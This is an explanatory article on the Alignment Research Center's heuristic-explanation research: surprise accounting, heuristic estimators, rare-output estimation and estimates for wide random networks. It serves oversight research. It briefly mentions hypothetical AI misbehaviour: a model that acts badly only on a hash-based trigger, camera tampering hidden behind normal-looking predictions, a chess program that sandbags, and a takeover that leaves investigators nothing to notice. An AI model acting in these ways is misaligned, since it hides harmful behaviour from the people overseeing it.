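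Hilton demonstrated this with a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and feeds them into two halves. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, arranged in layers of four, two and one, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

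There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so getting TRUE for all 256 has a surprise of 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, so the total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.

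**The NOT gates.** There are 15 pairs of matching wires in the two halves, counting the pair that enters the final gate. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire always has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Pointing this out takes 15 bits, which brings the total for the explanation to 16.

The halves therefore start with opposite signals, which have a correlation of −1. The explanation doesn't yet include which gates are AND and which are OR, so it treats each gate's type as random. Roughly speaking, when two matching gates are of different types, their outputs stay opposed, and when they are the same type, the opposition disappears. Each case is equally likely, so the correlation halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125.

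The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both halves are FALSE. If the halves were independent, this would happen with probability 0.25. The correlation reduces that by 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.03125, to 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.

Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Pointing this out for the seven pairs takes another 7 bits, which brings the explanation to 23 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The remaining surprise is 0 bits, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

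Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so he had no reason to expect a better explanation than this one. This explanation is also a proof, but a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be. For a circuit that computed a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation might treat the output as random.

ARC planned to have a computer find such explanations for real networks by starting with a general explanation and adjusting it to reduce the total surprise while the network trained. One difficulty is that a search that kept only clear improvements could miss the real explanation. In the circuit, the pattern of NOT gates improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit, but the next step, which depends on it, saves 84 bits.

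### Objections

One reader asked why it takes only 1 bit to point out an OR gate. Hilton replied that he had assumed a "reference class" of circuits in which every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and every wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. He agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and said this arbitrariness was an obstacle to making heuristic explanations precise. ARC was preparing a paper on the question, but the core problem remained unresolved.

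The choice makes little difference in the example. If there were four equally likely types of gate, the full explanation would take 31 bits instead of 23, which is still far better than the alternatives. The choice could matter much more for a real network, because it isn't clear what a typical network would look like without the structure that training gives it. Two researchers could make different reasonable assumptions and disagree about which explanation is best.

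Another reader pointed out that the method resembles minimum description length, an established principle for choosing the model that allows the shortest description of the data. Hilton agreed that the basic idea was the same but said surprise accounting answered a different question. Given the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would yield a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting has to explain why this particular circuit does so. He also wanted to allow explanations that combined several reference classes or used subjective ones, and admitted that much of the accounting was still ambiguous or informal.

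A third reader asked how the method could help when nobody knows in advance whether a network always behaves well. Hilton suggested using random tests to establish that bad behaviour is rare, finding the best explanation for its rarity, and checking what the explanation implies about untested inputs. For the circuit, someone who knew only that at least 99% of inputs give TRUE would probably arrive at the same 23-bit explanation, and could use it to show that all inputs do.

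Nobody had yet shown that the scoring works on a trained network. Wu had not calculated the total surprise of the argument about the largest-number network, but strongly suspected that it exceeded the limit of roughly one bit per parameter.

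## Whether heuristic explanations can be made to work

Surprise accounting is a way to grade a heuristic explanation, but ARC also needs a procedure that turns explanations into numbers. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this hypothetical procedure a heuristic estimator and lists the rules it should follow.

### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof of it, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator instead takes a mathematical expression and a set of heuristic arguments about it, and always returns a best guess at the expression's value. It doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guesses depends on the arguments it receives.

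Its main tool is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated unless an argument shows that they are related. For example, a random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

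Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, write G(Y | π) for the estimate of an expression Y given an argument π. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any calculation, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5. The estimate then changes as short proofs reveal the digits:

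- With no digits known, G(Y) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.
- Once a proof shows that the digit for √101 is 5, G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.
- Once another shows that the digit for √102 is 4, G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90.

After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The proof about √101 therefore moved the estimate slightly further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues had accepted in 2022 that even valid arguments would sometimes do this. They asked for six other properties instead:

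- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, an argument based on the proof keeps its estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
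- If no argument relates two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

Simple candidates are easy to rule out. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, and two of the properties, concerning irrelevance and independence, had no precise definition.

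### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper added the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The paper gives two ways to write this principle as a formula.

Iterated estimation concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ taken from it:

**G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)**

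The left side is a guess, using only the smaller set, at what the estimate will be after considering the larger one. The formula requires that guess to equal the current estimate. For example, before anyone works out the digit for √101, the best guess at the next estimate is 90. The next estimate turned out to be 90.5, but it could as easily have been lower than 90.

Error orthogonality also involves a second expression, X, and two sets of arguments, Π₁ and Π₂, both taken from Π:

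**G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0**

The first part, Y − G(Y | Π), is the error that remains after considering every argument in Π. The formula requires this error to have no predictable relationship with the estimate of X. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would make it more accurate.

Both formulas require G to estimate its own output, so an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without reasoning any better. The formulas are also hard to check for a complicated algorithm. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more objective test, called accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, on average over many expressions.

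They found barriers in both problems they studied. The first was to estimate the average product of several related quantities that follow bell curves. Finding an accurate estimator that is a weighted sum of predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjectured that more complicated estimators would also be infeasible, although approximate accuracy is achievable for some predictors. The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with a plus sign on every term. Linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate for three chosen predictors, but the paper still presents this problem as a barrier to the approach.

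These results don't rule out a good heuristic estimator, since accuracy is only one way to make the principle precise. But they show that even a reasonable-sounding requirement can take too much computation to meet.

### What ARC would use the estimates for

Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) describes two uses for heuristic explanations. One is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something rare and catastrophic. Developers usually search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, but these can be infeasible to find, for example if a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input has a particular value. An estimator could still calculate the risk by treating the hash as random. Developers could then choose models for which no explanation suggests a catastrophe, even a hypothetical one.

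The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model's output looks normal but arises for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes that an explanation of the normal predictions would not account for the second case, which would reveal the tampering.

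There has been little progress on this second use. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it had mostly been set aside for the time being.

A commenter on Hilton's post objected that ARC had built an ambitious plan on heuristic explanations without showing that they could support it. The commenter compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells. Cellular automata can be interesting even if physics isn't based on them. The commenter also wanted more experiments, such as working out which independence assumptions suit a network that recognises the random texture of a cat's fur.

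In its reply, ARC called this probably the best critique of its agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. ARC conceded that it had focused too much on specific requirements for estimators. It still defended looking for mathematical explanations instead of stories people can follow, partly because mechanistic interpretability had so far rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks.

### The test on rare outputs

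ARC's own method did not perform best in its first practical test either. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a small language model output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including random English words, Python code and strings of hexadecimal characters.

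They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling: they drew inputs that were likely to produce the target token, then corrected for drawing them too often. One chose the token at each position independently, favouring those that raised the target token's score. The other changed an input one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that raised the score together.

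Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method closest to a heuristic explanation, recorded the model's internal activations just before the output rather than searching for such inputs. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

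For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty was *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. This gives a penalty of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on average. The version that chose tokens independently did better on smaller models, and the version that could find combinations of tokens did better on larger ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the bell-curve baseline, which was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

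Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that do not search for inputs. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is much like adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Training it to lower an estimate made without searching could offer a new way to make bad behaviour rarer, and could work where searching is infeasible. But their only support for its working where searching is infeasible was a theoretical example, the hash function, and searching did better in their experiment. They also studied only single tokens, whereas the dangerous behaviour they had in mind would probably involve long sequences of outputs or actions.

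In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu, working outside ARC, criticised how Wu and Hilton had scored estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, which made the penalty infinite. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real risk wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu introduced a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

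They also found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Its two parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially when activations take extreme values. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It estimates what fraction of activations pass a low threshold, what fraction of those pass a higher one, and so on, then multiplies the fractions.

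When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could still win, because it erred toward overestimates. The new method also avoids searching for inputs, which supports part of ARC's argument. However, it models the activations by fitting a distribution to samples, so it does not explain why the network produces those activations.

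### Competing with sampling

After the language-model test, ARC moved to simpler networks, as Hilton explained in his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a new standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" method, given a suitable explanation of a network, can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing.

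ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate 1. A mechanistic method with no other information would change the estimate only for those hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, giving an average of 100/2ⁿ.

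The benefit comes from knowing the structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition separately would take only about three million.

An explanation could give a good estimate just by containing the answer, so ARC limits its length to roughly that of the network's parameters and requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions. In another version of the principle, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computing as the training.

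All this depends on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that any behaviour too unlikely to happen by chance has a structural explanation. For instance, a reversible circuit rearranges the possible strings of N bits. A random-looking circuit would have about a 1 in (2ᴺ)! chance of leaving every string unchanged, so if one did, there should be a reason. Eric Neyman of ARC has proposed a computational version of the principle, which remains a conjecture. A counterexample could be a serious obstacle, since some network behaviour might then have no explanation.

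ARC's first successes were with random mathematical problems. It reported doing as well as sampling at estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, how often random true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanents of matrices filled with random 1s and −1s. These results don't remove the 2024 barrier, which concerned a different requirement.

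### Wide random networks

The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed function to each number. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks before training, when their weights are still random. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu who worked on rare outputs.) Their method never runs an input through the network.

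The method tracks cumulants, statistics that describe the distribution of values in each layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with *n* neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ.

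The team had to be careful about which terms to ignore, because the covariance between two different neurons becomes small in a wide network but a neuron's variance does not. Without corrections for this and a related problem, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The team proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, provided ε is small enough. Its experiments used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

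With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps, which the team expects to be able to speed up.

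The method also worked for rare events. The team used it to estimate the chance that an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary runs. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. The method still outperformed the alternatives for events with a probability of nearly one in 57 million.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, the team used them to train a small network to imitate a slightly larger one. This worked, but was a little less efficient than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, to improve the estimates for random networks.

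### Small trained networks

The method may not carry over to trained networks, because it ignores high-order cumulants and training can make those the largest ones. In 2025 ARC reported progress, but not a full solution, for a very wide network with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how difficult even tiny networks can be to explain. ARC spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

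| Parameters | Numbers in list | Network's accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple linear formula. The network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC could work out the error rate with a handful of calculations, while measuring it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits, which ARC considered low enough to count as full understanding.

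This approach fails for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one left out. It used the idea to hand-build a larger network that was 99% accurate. But it couldn't explain most of the original network's 16 neurons or account for the errors in its approximations. ARC said matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

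A commenter on a later ARC post said that a private tool had calculated the 432-parameter network's exact accuracy from its weights. The reported figure, 0.953019, was identical to the sampled accuracy. Sampling normally leaves some random error, so the match suggests that the tool was accounting for the mistakes in that particular sample. That could help explain the mistakes, but it wouldn't meet ARC's challenge of predicting the accuracy without relying on samples.

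Winer acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, where an estimator must account for structure in a network, and wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Large models add further problems. Their real inputs come from people, so no formula describes those inputs exactly. It might also be impossible to recover a network's structure from its weights after training, so ARC wants to track the structure as it forms.

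### How likely the programme is to succeed

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thought it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gave less than even odds that finding the explanation would be about as easy as training the network. If the approach is going to fail, he saw a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its research with AI.

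*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction for non-specialists, welcomes ARC's attempt to give mechanistic interpretability a definite goal instead of slogans about completely reverse-engineering networks. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the research area, expects success to produce alignment methods that people can understand. That is probably too optimistic about the explanations themselves, because ARC says they could be as long and incomprehensible as the networks.

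Christiano illustrated this with a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. ARC's estimator would give it a lower chance of winning those games but would never report that the program wasn't trying.

Another commenter questioned whether this would be enough for alignment. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, and nothing inside the model determines which. ARC would therefore still need to specify what counts as a bad outcome, a problem that Winer called the most neglected part of its agenda. Christiano suggested using the estimator to assess how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong. He acknowledged that this could miss a takeover that left investigators nothing to notice.
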